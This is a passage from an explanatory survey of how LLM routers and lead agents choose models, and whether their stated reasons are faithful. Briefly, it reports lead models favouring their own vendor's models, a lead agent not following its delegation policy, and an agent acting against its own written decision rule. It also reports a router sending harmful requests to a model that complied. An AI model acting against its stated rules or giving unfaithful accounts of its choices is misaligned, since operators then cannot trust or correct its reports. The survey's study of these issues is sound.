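where θ is the model's ability on 25 dimensions, a is how much each dimension matters for the query, and b is the query's difficulty. The router then chooses the model with the highest value of α × P − β × C, where C is the model's price as a share of the most expensive model's and α and β add up to 1.

Song and colleagues trained the router on the results of 20 models on 24,430 queries. With α set to 0.8, it correctly answered 80.67% of new queries from the same eight datasets, compared with 77.53% for GPT-4o alone. The router cost about a thirtieth as much. But the pool contained a better model than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-Chat scored 81% on the training queries, and its price per output token was under 3% of GPT-4o's. Always using DeepSeek-Chat would probably have done as well as the router.

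In this formula, difficulty lowers every model's chance of success without changing which model has the best chance. It does change the gap between their chances, and therefore whether the better model is worth its price. Suppose a · θ is 1.0 for one model and 1.1 for another. At a difficulty of 1, their chances are 50% and 52.5%. For a very easy query, with a difficulty of −5, both chances are above 99.7%, and for a very hard one, with a difficulty of 7, both are below 0.3%. The cheaper model is the better choice in both of these extreme cases, so "this query was difficult" is an incomplete reason for choosing a strong model.

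Song and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with three kinds of evidence. They plot the estimated abilities of a few models and find that larger models mostly score higher than smaller ones in the same family. They compare two mathematics problems and find that the one with the higher difficulty label also has the higher estimated difficulty, which would happen half the time by chance. They also report that the router sent 80% of the hardest 30% of queries to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest 30% to a cheaper model, Qwen2.5-32B.

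The last pattern may not reflect sensible economy, because the two models' prices were so close that DeepSeek-Chat needed a predicted advantage of only 0.2 percentage points to win, and the router's predictions were far less precise than that. By its own measure of quality and cost, the router's first choice was the best of the 20 models in 2.72% of cases, compared with 5% for random picking. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to models performing almost identically. That is a fair defence of the router's accuracy, but it also means that it would usually be false to explain a choice by saying the model was the most suitable.

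An ability score may also not measure what its label describes. The 25 dimensions have no names in the basic version, but a second version gives them labels such as reasoning, mathematical calculation and cultural understanding, and uses GPT-4o Mini to decide which ones a group of similar questions requires. This version rated DeepSeek-Chat below the much smaller Ministral-8B on "ethical and moral consideration". Song and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little on the subject, or that a model with broader knowledge is more prone to unbounded answers. If the first explanation is right, the score has little to do with ethics, but it can still affect which model the router chooses.

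The study did not change an ability or a difficulty to check whether the router's choice changed as the explanation predicted. The formula makes such a test easy, but the study claims that its explanations are faithful without testing this.

### Readable features of the text

*LLMRank* describes prompts with named features, such as the task type, the number of reasoning steps, the subject and the expected form of the answer. It also includes signals from a small model that attempts the prompt first. A neural network uses the features to predict each candidate model's quality minus λ times its cost.

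However, the network also receives an embedding of the prompt, so the named features are not a bottleneck. Information they leave out can still affect the choice through the embedding. The log might list a prompt as a biology question of moderate complexity when the network was responding to wording that no feature records.

The router averaged 0.843 on 5,193 test prompts, compared with 0.812 for GPT-4, at about a third of GPT-4's cost. The 89.2% figure cited for it is its quality as a percentage of the ideal router's. This figure leaves out cost, and the ideal router spent less than a quarter as much.

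*LLMRank* claims that feature attributions explain its router's choices but reports no attributions. It also doesn't report results without the named features or without the embedding, which would show how much the router depends on each. In the paper's one worked example, the router sends a multiple-choice question about cells to Mixtral. The stated reason is that the question requires knowledge of biology, but that would fit the choice of any competent model.

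*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the embedding altogether. Its router counts patterns in the text using regular expressions, which are short formulas for finding sequences of characters. One pattern matches digits, another capitalised words, and others mathematical symbols or the line beginnings typical of Python code.

To find useful patterns, Lu and colleagues started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. They sorted 16,384 of these features into 128 groups. Claude Opus 5 then wrote candidate patterns for each group and revised them using scores for how well the patterns tracked the group's activity. The finished router uses only the patterns. It counts their matches in a query, and a forest of 100 to 300 decision trees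 predicts each model's score from the counts.

Across four benchmarks, this router averaged 76.43% accuracy, almost the same as the 76.41% of the best router built on embeddings. The best single models averaged 73.50%. Lu and colleagues gave every router the same kind of forest, so the comparison isolates the effect of replacing the embedding with readable counts. They also found that enlarging the embedding model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters barely improved routing. Much of what routers learn from these benchmarks may therefore come from surface features of the text.

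Although the forest's inputs are readable counts, nobody can follow how its 300 trees reach a choice. Lu and colleagues also tried a single tree with at most 128 end points, which a person could follow in about seven yes-or-no questions if the tree were balanced. It scored 75.17%, which is 1.26 points below the forest and close to the largest drop for Routesplain. Using readable counts had not lowered the score. The single tree may be more useful to an operator who wants reasons, and it keeps more than half of the forest's gain over the best single models.

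The pattern names can also mislead. "sports_cap_num_weighted" looks for capitalised words in mid-sentence and numbers of up to three digits, so it matches "Ask Maria about the 14 unused days", which has nothing to do with sport. Readers can check what the pattern counts because it is published in full, which they can't do with an ability score learned from text.

The 128 patterns include three identical counts of digits and five identical counts of capitalised words. An engineer testing whether digits mattered would have to change all three digit counts together, and SHAP might assign each only a third of their joint importance.

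Surface patterns may also work for a reason that would not hold once the router is deployed. In the trained forest, 68% of a query's nearest neighbours came from the same source dataset, compared with 18% for random pairs. The router may be recognising which dataset a question comes from and picking the model that did best on that dataset. Lu and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by removing the standard wording around each dataset's questions, but the questions themselves still carry the dataset's style. An explanation that cites mathematical symbols could therefore be faithful to the router's decision and still give an operator a poor idea of how the router would handle a real customer's formula.

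The main experiments measure accuracy, speed and robustness to rewording. When another model paraphrased the queries, accuracy fell from 76.43% to 74.92%. The router still works on reworded text, but this result doesn't show whether it made the same choice for each query, or why. None of these experiments changes a count to see how the router's choice changes, so they don't test faithfulness either.

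### From single queries to dependent subtasks

Each of the four routers receives one query, chooses one model and is scored on one answer. *LLMRank* states that it does not capture dependencies between related or sequential prompts, and the other three experiments don't test them either. In an agentic workflow, a later subtask often includes an earlier model's output, so the choice of model at one step changes the query at the next.

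This makes Routesplain's most important concept hard to define. Suppose the model searching the support desk's documents misses a clause in the customer's contract. Every model will then calculate the wrong refund, so the refund step will have the highest possible complexity even though the arithmetic is simple. A router trained on such records would learn to send refunds to expensive models, and its explanation would faithfully report high complexity, but the engineer would do better to fix the search.

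The code-repair questions come closest to a dependent step because each contains a faulty program written by another model. Štorek and colleagues found that the models differed more on repairs than on writing code from scratch, with some reversals. For example, o3 did worse than the cheaper o4 mini on repairs involving cryptography and networks. So a model's record on fresh tasks may not reliably predict how well it handles another model's mistakes. But the router did not choose which model wrote the faulty code, and the study did not measure whether a different choice at the first step would have made the repair unnecessary.

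Input length is another obstacle. The pattern-counting router's test queries had a median length of 249 characters, but the support desk's diagnosis step takes about 2,000 tokens of input, including retrieved documents. Of the router's 128 features, 124 are plain counts, which grow with the text. Late in a job, these counts could exceed any in the training data and mostly reflect the documents rather than the work to be done.

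Measuring how every choice affects every later step is impractical for a large pool of models. With 16 models and six steps, a single ticket can be run in about 16.8 million ways. With two models there are only 64, and many share their early steps, so 126 model calls per ticket cover them all. At 12 cents for a step on GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.15 cents on GPT-6 Luna, running 100 tickets in every possible way would cost about $765. The results would show how often a router that judges each step on its own picks a model that spoils a later step, and whether this could be predicted from its stated reasons.

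## Inferring a router's reasons from its choices

Many routers give no reasons for their choices, but an outsider can look for a pattern by sending such a router many requests and recording which model it picks each time.

### How such an audit works

The auditor starts with requests that resemble the real work and records the router's choice for each one. The auditor then describes each request by properties that people can read, such as its subject, its length and whether it contains code, and fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, that predicts the router's choice from those properties. Researchers call this a surrogate model. Unlike LIME, which explains a single choice, it describes the router's overall pattern of choices.

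With enough properties, a surrogate can fit almost any record of choices, including random ones. The auditor therefore needs to test it on choices that weren't used to fit it. If it correctly predicts the router's choice on 90% of 400 held-back tickets, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But if the router sends 85% of tickets to one model, always guessing that model is right 85% of the time, so the surrogate's properties add only 5 points.

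As another check, the auditor randomly reassigns the recorded choices to the requests, refits the surrogate, and repeats this a few hundred times. Shuffling keeps the number of times the router chose each model but breaks any link between request and choice. If the surrogate rarely fits the shuffled data as well as the real data, the pattern it found is probably not due to chance.

A surrogate that passes both checks predicts the router's choices on similar requests, but it may rely on different factors than the router does, as in Rudin's example of predicting reoffending. The rule "Refund tickets go to model A" could predict well only because refund tickets are long and the router sends long tickets to A. The auditor can test whether topic or length determines the choice by padding a short refund ticket with harmless text and resending it, which requires no access to the router's internals.

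### A language model with no stated preference

In *LLM Routing as Reasoning*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) audited a language model acting as a router. They gave xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast a table of 25 unnamed OpenAI models with 34 properties, such as price, speed and context window (how much text a model can handle at once). Grok had to mark each model 1 if it suited the user's preference and 0 if it did not. The prompt allowed no other output, so there was no written reason to examine.

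Grok followed explicit preferences well. In 18 runs where the user asked for something cheaper, every model it marked was cheaper in the way the user wanted. It marked 93% of the qualifying models when the request was precise and 80% when the user just asked for "a cheaper model".

In another 218 runs, the prompt gave the user's preference as "NONE". A neutral router would accept all 25 models or none. Grok accepted all 25 in 107 runs, but in the other 111 it returned a shortlist. Eight models appeared on these shortlists much more often than the rest: o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

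To find out what the favourites had in common, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 19 yes-or-no conditions about the models' properties and fitted a weighted sum to the 111 shortlists:

P(shortlisted) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + sum of the weights of the conditions met)))

The fitting method penalises every weight, which pushes the less useful ones to zero. Six conditions kept a weight, and b was −1.80.

| Condition | Weight |
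|---|---|
| Maximum output in the top quarter | 0.93 |
| Reasoning enabled | 0.93 |
| Context window at or above the median | 0.80 |
| Reasoning enabled and cached input available | 0.78 |
| Context window in the top quarter and cached input available | 0.22 |
| Cached input available and low output price for its intelligence rating | 0.03 |

Cached input is text that a provider has already processed and charges less to process again. GPT-5 meets the first five conditions, which gives it an 86% chance of being shortlisted. The original GPT-4 meets none and has a 14% chance.

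Nguyen and colleagues measured the fit by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen model that Grok shortlisted a higher score than a randomly chosen model that it left out, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula's AUC was 0.88 on the real data and averaged 0.50 on shuffled data. At most about one shuffle in 200 did as well as the real data.

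Grok was clearly not choosing at random, so a language model used as a router may favor some models even when the operator states no preference. This might be sensible. Grok never shortlisted the models with the lowest intelligence rating, and most operators would also leave those out. But an operator who assumed the router was neutral would not know that those models had been excluded.

The weights are much weaker evidence about which properties attracted Grok. All eight favourites are reasoning models with a large maximum output and cheaper cached input, so the data can hardly separate these properties. The context condition holds for every model except GPT-4 and three versions of GPT-3.5 (21 of 25), so its weight may only reflect Grok's avoidance of the oldest models. Position in the table may also have influenced Grok, since seven of the eight favourites are in rows 17 to 24 of the published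 table and the prompt kept the rows in a fixed order. Reordering the rows and asking Grok again could rule this out, which shuffling the recorded choices cannot do. It would be just as easy to test the reasoning property by changing only that entry in GPT-5's row.

The AUC also appears to come from the same runs that Nguyen and colleagues used to fit the formula. They held back whole runs when choosing the strength of the penalty, but every run contained the same 25 models, so this tests whether Grok chooses consistently across runs rather than whether the formula would predict its response to a new model. For that kind of prediction, there are effectively only 25 examples, and the formula has 19 conditions to explain them. The formula also leaves out the 107 runs in which Grok accepted everything, so it can't predict when Grok will be selective. Another language model, or a table with several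 vendors' products, might produce quite different weights.

### When the expensive model starts ahead

Researchers who can see a router's scores can find a hidden preference more directly. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied trained routers on RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from 11 models. As the budget rose, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An ideal router that always picked the cheapest model with the best answer would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

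Lai and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score of model i on query x = average score of model i + adjustment for query x

The average is the same whatever the user asks. The adjustment is how much a particular query raises or lowers the model's score. They then measured how often the router preferred an expensive model when a cheaper one did as well. A router with no preference would do so about 50% of the time.

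| Type of router | Full score | Average only | Adjustment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

In the first three types, the preference for expensive models comes entirely from the fixed average. How the preference enters that average depends on how the router learns. A regression router predicts each model's quality, and its predictions tend to shrink toward the model's overall average. A nearest-neighbour router averages results on similar past queries, and its preference for expensive models grew as Lai and colleagues widened the set of neighbours. A ranking router learns from pairs in which one model beat the other. It learns nothing from ties, so a model that usually wins keeps its advantage even when a cheaper one would do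 equally well.

The classification router had almost no such preference. It learns from labels that identify one winning model per query, and those labels depend on how often each model wins and how the researchers break ties. The resulting averages do not necessarily favour the expensive models.

Lai and colleagues also tested how a fixed bonus affects artificial scores. With random noise alone, the expensive model scored higher in 50.0% of the RouterBench comparisons. Adding a small fixed bonus for the more capable models raised this to 79.3%, while assigning the same bonuses to models at random returned it to 48.7%.

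This matters for explanations because people expect a router to react to the request. Suppose a router's average score is 0.80 for an expensive model and 0.70 for a cheap one. A customer's ticket lowers the expensive model's score by 0.03 and raises the cheap model's by 0.04. The expensive model still wins, 0.77 to 0.74. A faithful explanation would be that the expensive model usually scores higher and the ticket didn't shift the scores enough to change the outcome. "Sent to the expensive model because the query is hard" would be unfaithful, because the ticket moved both scores in the cheap model's favour.

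Budgets can hide the same preference. In these experiments, a higher budget did not change any model's score. It only made GPT-4 eligible, and the router then chose GPT-4 because its score was already the highest. An operator who saw similar queries move to GPT-4 after a budget increase might wrongly conclude that the router had a new reason to prefer it.

The table covers only cases where both models did equally well, so even a perfect adjustment would give no reason to favour the expensive one. It therefore doesn't show that difficulty is always a false reason. On a query that only GPT-4 can answer, the adjustment may well decide the choice. An operator with access to the scores can check each request by ranking the models on their averages alone. If the same model still wins, the averages are enough to explain the choice.

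Deleting the averages would be a poor fix because they contain real information about which models are better, and Lai and colleagues report that removing them often led to worse answers. Their router, EquiRouter, instead learns to choose the cheaper of two equally good models. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on RouterBench at 89% of GPT-4's cost, compared with 98% for the best competing router. But most of that saving came from other parts of the design. Across four benchmarks, the preference for the cheaper model lowered the cost by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

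### Routers that settle on one model

Feng and colleagues point out that routers based on overall ratings ignore the query and choose by general model quality. This is the extreme case of the split above, where every adjustment is zero.

Training can unintentionally produce a router that nearly always picks the same model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router whose training examples mostly named the smallest model as the right choice. On 3,000 test queries, it picked the right model 79.3% of the time, the same rate as always choosing the smallest. It almost never identified queries that needed a larger model. Its accuracy stayed within 0.03 percentage points whether it used all 13 input features, only those about length, or all except those. The explanation "sent to the small model because the query is simple" would therefore be unfaithful for this router,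 even when the query was simple. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the router got 39.2% right, while choosing the best model for each question would have reached about 83%.

Counting how often a router picks each model is a cheap way to notice this. Lai, Hu and Ye (2026), in *RouteJudge*, present a public platform on which 19 routers choose from the same 17 models for each user's query. Some of the routers concentrate heavily on a few models, and others spread their choices widely. The platform summarises the spread as normalised entropy:

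H = −Σ p(m) × log₂ p(m) ÷ log₂ 17

Here p(m) is the share of queries that go to model m. H is 0 if one model gets every query and 1 if all 17 get equal shares. A router that sends 95% of queries to one model and divides the rest evenly has an H of about 0.12. If that router logs every choice as a response to the particular demands of the query, an operator has good reason to doubt the log.

A router may concentrate its choices on one model simply because that model is the best value. A wide spread doesn't prove careful matching, since a router that picked at random would score close to 1. On RouteJudge, users also set their own budgets, which determine which models are available. A router could look versatile just because its users had different budgets, so the fairest comparison is between queries with the same budget. The evidence is also limited, with 261 matches recorded by June 2026.

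The platform also records how often two routers agree. Raw agreement can mislead when both send most queries to the same model. Two routers that each send 90% of queries to one model, regardless of what the query says, would agree on at least 81% of them by chance. The platform therefore also uses Cohen's kappa, a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

### Topic in place of difficulty

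A router's choices can depend on the request without reflecting its difficulty. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested routers on easy tasks, where a weak model should do as well as a strong one. Three of the routers came from RouteLLM, and two were commercial routers in Amazon's Bedrock service. The table shows the share of queries each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

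| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple arithmetic | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93.8% | 45% |
| RouteLLM, Llama-based | 92% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 55% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 65.3% | 75% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 79.5% | 70% |

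The RouteLLM routers sent nearly all code and arithmetic to the strong model, including exercises from the first chapters of a programming textbook. A log that described these exercises as difficult would be wrong. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the Bedrock routers have the same weakness, but their figures support this only for arithmetic and translation, since both Bedrock routers sent most of the easy code to the weaker model.

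Kassem and colleagues also added words related to mathematics or programming to prompts about writing, science and role play that had gone to the weak model. On average, 98% of the choices switched to the strong model. This is better evidence of a topic shortcut than the table, because the underlying request stayed the same. However, they do not report adding unrelated words for comparison, so part of the effect could come from lengthening or disrupting the prompt.

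A router's choices also depend on the operator's settings. When Kassem and colleagues raised the threshold for using the strong model from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of mathematics questions sent to it fell from 100% to zero, so the subject alone did not determine which model received them. All of those questions must have scored between the two thresholds, which suggests that the router hardly distinguished between them.

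Such shortcuts can affect safety as well as cost. The matrix-factorisation router sent 96% of a set of harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B. In the tests, Mistral-7B complied with all of them, while the strong model, GPT-4o, refused every one that came without persuasive wording.

A larger and more recent audit covers six commercial routers, from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, vLLM, Not Diamond, Nadir and Orca. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) sent 800 queries from 17 benchmarks to these routers in 14 settings. They defined a query's difficulty as the share of 26 models that failed on it. They used a statistic called gamma to measure whether harder queries went to more capable models. Among all pairs of queries that differ in both difficulty and the capability of the chosen model, gamma is the share in which the harder query went to the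 more capable model, minus the share in which the easier one did.

The highest gamma in any setting was +0.18, meaning that the harder query got the more capable model in 59% of pairs. The benchmark a query came from predicted the choice of model much better than difficulty did. Wang and colleagues measured this link on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means that the benchmark determines the choice. Thirteen settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79. vLLM's router, which is designed to sort queries by category, scored highest. Among queries from the same benchmark, most settings showed no clear link between difficulty and the model chosen.

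Orca scored about zero for source and +0.05 for difficulty, so neither property explains its choices. A count of its selections would still make it look versatile, because it spread the queries from each benchmark over dozens of models.

A router whose choices follow the source benchmark may still be responding to difficulty, because some benchmarks are harder than others. Wang and colleagues built a router that predicts difficulty, and its choices followed the source about as closely as those of many commercial routers. It differed from them within each benchmark, where its gamma was between +0.29 and +0.53. Even so, it was no more accurate than choosing at random between the same two models at the same cost. The cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was only 1.6 points less accurate overall than Claude Opus 5, which left little to gain from routing.

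A router can also have a low gamma without being faulty. As in IRT-Router's formula, an expensive model adds little on queries that are too hard for both models, so a router that limits spending reserves it for moderately hard ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with Opus 5 and a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b. Giving Opus 5 the second-hardest fifth of queries produced 6.3 points more accuracy than giving it the hardest fifth. A router that allocated queries this way could have a gamma near zero, because its use of the strong model would rise with difficulty and then fall. Counting its choices separately at each level of difficulty would reveal this pattern.

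A router may also choose a model based on expected answer length, which an explanation might present as difficulty. Longer answers cost more, so a router can save money by using the expensive model for queries it expects to have short answers. In five of the 14 settings, the router tended to send queries with shorter answers to more expensive models, even though queries with longer answers were usually harder.

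These are all benchmark queries in English, and each model answered each query only once. Real requests carry no benchmark label, so the routers must have responded to something that varies with the source, such as subject, format or wording. The audit can't show which, but an operator could find out by rewriting the same problem in the style of another benchmark and checking whether the router's choice changes.

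In an agentic workflow, the kind of subtask plays much the same role as the source. An operator can log a few hundred of the router's choices and count how many match a simple table that assigns one model to each kind of subtask. If nearly all of them match, the operator could use the table instead of the router.

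## When the agent itself decides what to delegate

An auditor can test a separate router by sending it hundreds of requests and recording which models it picks. Testing is harder when a lead model picks workers during the job, because each choice depends on everything the lead has done so far.

### How a hand-off works

The lead delegates by calling a tool, as it would call a search engine. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system where the lead creates workers as it needs them. The call has four fields: an instruction, background from earlier attempts, the name of a model, and the tools the worker may use. Only the instruction and the model name are required, and the lead has no field in which to give a reason. At the support desk, the call might consist of "Calculate the refund for the unused months of this annual plan" and the name of a cheap model. The worker returns an amount and the lead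 continues.

A log of such calls shows what the lead delegated and to which model, but it contains no comparison of the candidates. The lead writes its output one token at a time, and the worker's name is a few of those tokens. Feng and colleagues point out that when a fine-tuned language model acts as the router, a single pass through its network represents the request and the candidates and scores the candidates. The router need not produce a separate table of scores. Even if the software saved the probability of each possible name, an engineer would learn how close the choice was, but not why the lead chose that worker.

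*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how lead models delegate without a rule to follow. It ran 11 models from seven vendors on 23,375 tasks in total, and each lead could pass subtasks to any of the other ten models. When the leads were given only the other models' names, 14.2% of hand-offs went to the model with the best record on the relevant skill, compared with roughly 10% for random picking. Cards listing each model's measured pass rates raised this share to 20.8% when the lead had them from the start, and to 29.5% when it had to request them. Cards compiled from vendors' claims and public leaderboards lowered it to 7.5%. The leads also picked models from their own vendor 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected by chance.

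A lead that explained such a choice only by skill might therefore leave out part of the cause. The percentages are rough, however, because the study inferred the relevant skill from the lead's steps before the hand-off. If a lead had been searching documents and then delegated a calculation, the expected choice would have been the best searcher. Average task quality hardly differed between these conditions, so an operator looking only at results would not have noticed that the leads chose differently.

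A language model can also grade the lead's delegation, as in *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), where leads picked workers' models from written descriptions. The grade reflects whether an assignment looks suitable, not why the lead made it.

### A delegation policy built from past runs

Arya and Jain's method, partial routing, measures how the lead and the worker performed on past jobs and turns the results into a short written policy, which gives the lead reasons for delegating before the job starts. The lead still decides when to hand something over and how much to include, whereas Topaz fixes the assignments in advance.

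Building the policy starts with both models doing the same tasks alone. A language model, the annotator, reads the logs and labels every step with a recurring subtask, such as planning or verification, adding a new subtask when none fits. On five web applications, it found nine subtasks in 1,055 steps. Another language model, the judge, then scores both models from 0 to 10 on each subtask. It gets the final test results and both models' steps, but not the models' names.

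Two quantities summarise each subtask:

saving = 1 − worker's average cost ÷ lead's average cost

risk = 0.5 × average quality drop + 0.5 × worst quality drop

The quality drop on a task is the lead's score minus the worker's, divided by 10, and an average or worst drop below zero counts as zero. Including the worst drop penalises a worker that usually does well but sometimes fails badly. The operator then chooses a setting δ (delta) between 0 and 1, which determines how much weight savings have:

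D = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk

Under the policy, the lead should delegate the subtask by default if D is at least 0.15 and keep it if D is −0.15 or lower. For values in between, the lead decides case by case.

Verification, which covers running and testing the finished application, took up about half of all steps. It cost 38.4 cents per application on the lead and 15.0 cents on the worker, a relative saving of 0.61. The average quality drop was 0.20 and the worst was 0.40, so the risk was 0.30.

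| δ | δ × saving | (1 − δ) × risk | D | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.270 | −0.209 | Keep |
| 0.40 | 0.244 | 0.180 | +0.064 | Conditional |
| 0.75 | 0.458 | 0.075 | +0.383 | Delegate |

An engineer can also work out that the tier changes to conditional verification at a δ of about 0.16 and to verification by the worker at about 0.49. Arya and Jain add two exceptions to the formula. Coordination work, such as planning and wrapping up, always stays with the lead, and a subtask with unreliable scores is always conditional. Client-side scripting is one such subtask, partly because the lead's own scores on it ranged from 1 to 9.

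At δ = 0.75, quality has almost no effect on what the policy delegates, although the policy appears to weigh it against cost. Even the maximum risk of 1 would only reduce verification's D to 0.208, which still means "delegate". The policy would also delegate any other subtask with a saving above 0.53, whatever its risk, and the worker saved at least 0.60 on every subtask in both of the main trials. At this setting, then, the policy delegates verification because the worker is cheap. The explanation "The worker is cheaper and only somewhat weaker" would be plausible but not faithful, since the tier would be the same however weak the worker was. Quality scores matter only if they are erratic enough to trigger the exception for unreliable scores. Arya and Jain report that four repetitions of the judging reproduced every tier at δ = 0.75, but nearly any set of consistent scores would have done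 so.

### Results on two benchmarks

Arya and Jain tested the policy on two kinds of work. On ViBench, agents build web applications from written requirements, and an automated tester scores the result from 0 to 100. GLM 5.2 was the lead and MiniMax M3 the worker on ten applications not used in the profiling, with three runs each. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6.1 Sol was the lead and GPT-6 Luna the worker on 23 command-line tasks, with two runs each.

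Partial routing was compared with several alternatives. Jev is a commercial model that reads the task and short descriptions of the two models, then assigns the whole task to one of them. The hindsight router picks whichever model did better on each task when working alone, which is information no real router would have in advance. In the "plan only" condition, the lead sees the list of subtasks but has no worker. In the "unguided" condition, it has a worker but no policy.

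| Method | ViBench score | Terminal-Bench passes | ViBench cost per build | Terminal-Bench cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | 60.9% | $0.67 | $1.19 |
| Policy, δ = 0.40 | 72.9 | 54.3% | $0.66 | $1.08 |
| Policy, δ = 0.10 | 65.4 | 54.3% | $0.60 | $0.98 |
| Unguided | 75.6 | 54.3% | $0.59 | $1.07 |
| Plan only | 68.9 | 58.7% | $0.50 | $0.99 |
| Hindsight router | 71.0 | 58.7% | $0.79 | $0.84 |
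| Jev | 60.5 | 50.0% | $0.72 | $1.05 |
| Lead alone | 70.2 | 54.3% | $0.83 | $1.17 |
| Worker alone | 46.9 | 8.7% | $0.20 | $0.39 |

Partial routing at δ = 0.75 has the highest score on both benchmarks, but the samples are small. On Terminal-Bench, it passed 28 of 46 runs, compared with 25 for the lead alone and 27 for the lead with a plan. Chance could easily produce such differences. The median task took 69 minutes with partial routing, compared with 14 for the lead alone, because the lead waits for its workers.

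The ViBench scores varied widely between runs. Across all 15 applications, including the five used for profiling, partial routing at δ = 0.75 scored 88.1 in the first run but averaged 80.8 over three, so the other two runs must have averaged about 77, or 11 points lower than the first. Given this variation, the policy's 2.9-point advantage over unguided delegation on the held-out applications is weak evidence that it improves on the lead agent's own judgment. The 8.3-point advantage over GLM 5.2 working alone is more promising.

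Results with other models were mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 15 of the 23 command-line tasks, one more than Kimi alone, at 8% lower cost. On the web applications, Sol with Luna was much cheaper than Sol alone but scored lower.

### Why more delegation went with better scores

In the formula, delegation saves money at some risk to quality. But on the held-out ViBench applications, as δ rose from 0.10 to 0.40 and 0.75, the score rose from 65.4 to 72.9 and 78.5, and the cost per build rose from $0.60 to $0.67. Costs also rose with δ on Terminal-Bench. An engineer who trusted the risk figures and lowered δ to get better applications would have got worse ones.

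Part of the mismatch arises because the inputs don't accurately reflect delegated work. The quality scores come from runs in which the worker built everything alone, so its server code was built on its own database design. A worker that receives a clear brief and starts from the lead's design may do much better. The savings figures also leave out what the lead spends on writing briefs and checking results. On Terminal-Bench, the worker was 60% to 89% cheaper on every subtask, yet the runs that delegated the most cost slightly more than using the lead alone.

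Arya and Jain suspect that delegation helped because each worker starts with an empty context and returns a short report, which leaves less history in the lead's context. This is plausible, since models tend to do worse with long and distracting inputs, but Arya and Jain did not test it. However, *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents with leads that delegated searches, and found that delegation reduced accuracy more often than not. The leads often added context to the queries they passed on.

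The amount of delegation can't be the whole explanation either. GLM used its worker in 10 of 30 builds both with no policy and with the policy at δ = 0.10, and gave it a similar share of the steps (13% and 11%), but the scores were 75.6 and 65.4. Which subtasks the lead delegated may have mattered more than how much it delegated, or the difference may be largely noise. Finding out would require a record of which subtasks the workers did.

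### Whether the lead followed its policy

Arya and Jain did not systematically check whether the lead delegated the subtasks that the policy assigned to the worker. A tier explains a hand-off only if the lead acted on it, so the missing check limits how well the policy can explain any particular run.

On Terminal-Bench, the number of times Sol handed off work fitted the policy well. At δ = 0.10, the policy required Sol to keep all the work, and it never delegated in 46 runs. At δ = 0.40, all the work except exploring the environment and finishing up was conditional, and Sol delegated about as often as it did without a policy (175 hand-offs, compared with 199). At δ = 0.75, the policy assigned this work to the worker by default, and the number rose to 287. This is good evidence that the policy influenced how much Sol delegated, but the totals don't show whether it handed over the right subtasks.

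GLM followed its policy less closely on ViBench. At δ = 0.75, the policy's default was to delegate six of the nine subtasks, including server code, page markup and verification, but GLM used the worker in only 19 of 30 builds. It did all the work itself in the other 11, although building a web application requires at least some of those six subtasks. The explanation "markup went to the worker because it is 91% cheaper there" would be false for those 11 builds.

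Verification is the clearest case of a policy failing to describe behaviour. In the first run at δ = 0.75, GLM still took an average of 43 verification steps per build, more than half of all its steps, compared with about 36 without any policy. Conflicting instructions may explain this better than disobedience does. The general instructions that accompanied the policy required the lead to check every piece of returned work itself instead of trusting the worker's report. The lead therefore had to depart from the tier to follow those instructions, and could have followed the tier only by delegating all the testing.

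The two instructions could be compatible if the worker does the routine testing and the lead briefly checks the result, but the policy should specify this division of work. A rule of precedence would also help. The prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, states that a specified plan for coordinating workers strictly overrides the lead's default judgment. A similar rule could tell the lead whether the tier or the instruction to check comes first, and an engineer which one to compare with the log.

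An agent may state a clear rule and then not follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined a poker-playing agent that wrote down its estimates and its decision rule before acting. In one hand, it estimated its share of the pot at 0.42. Its rule was to raise above 0.217, but it described its hand as marginal and did not raise. Across 218 such errors, the agent nearly always chose the more cautious action, and its estimate was on average 0.19 above the threshold. A second model showed a different pattern. Like the poker agent, a lead could restate its rule that the worker handles verification, then verify the work itself because the application seemed important.

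### Reasons written before the choice

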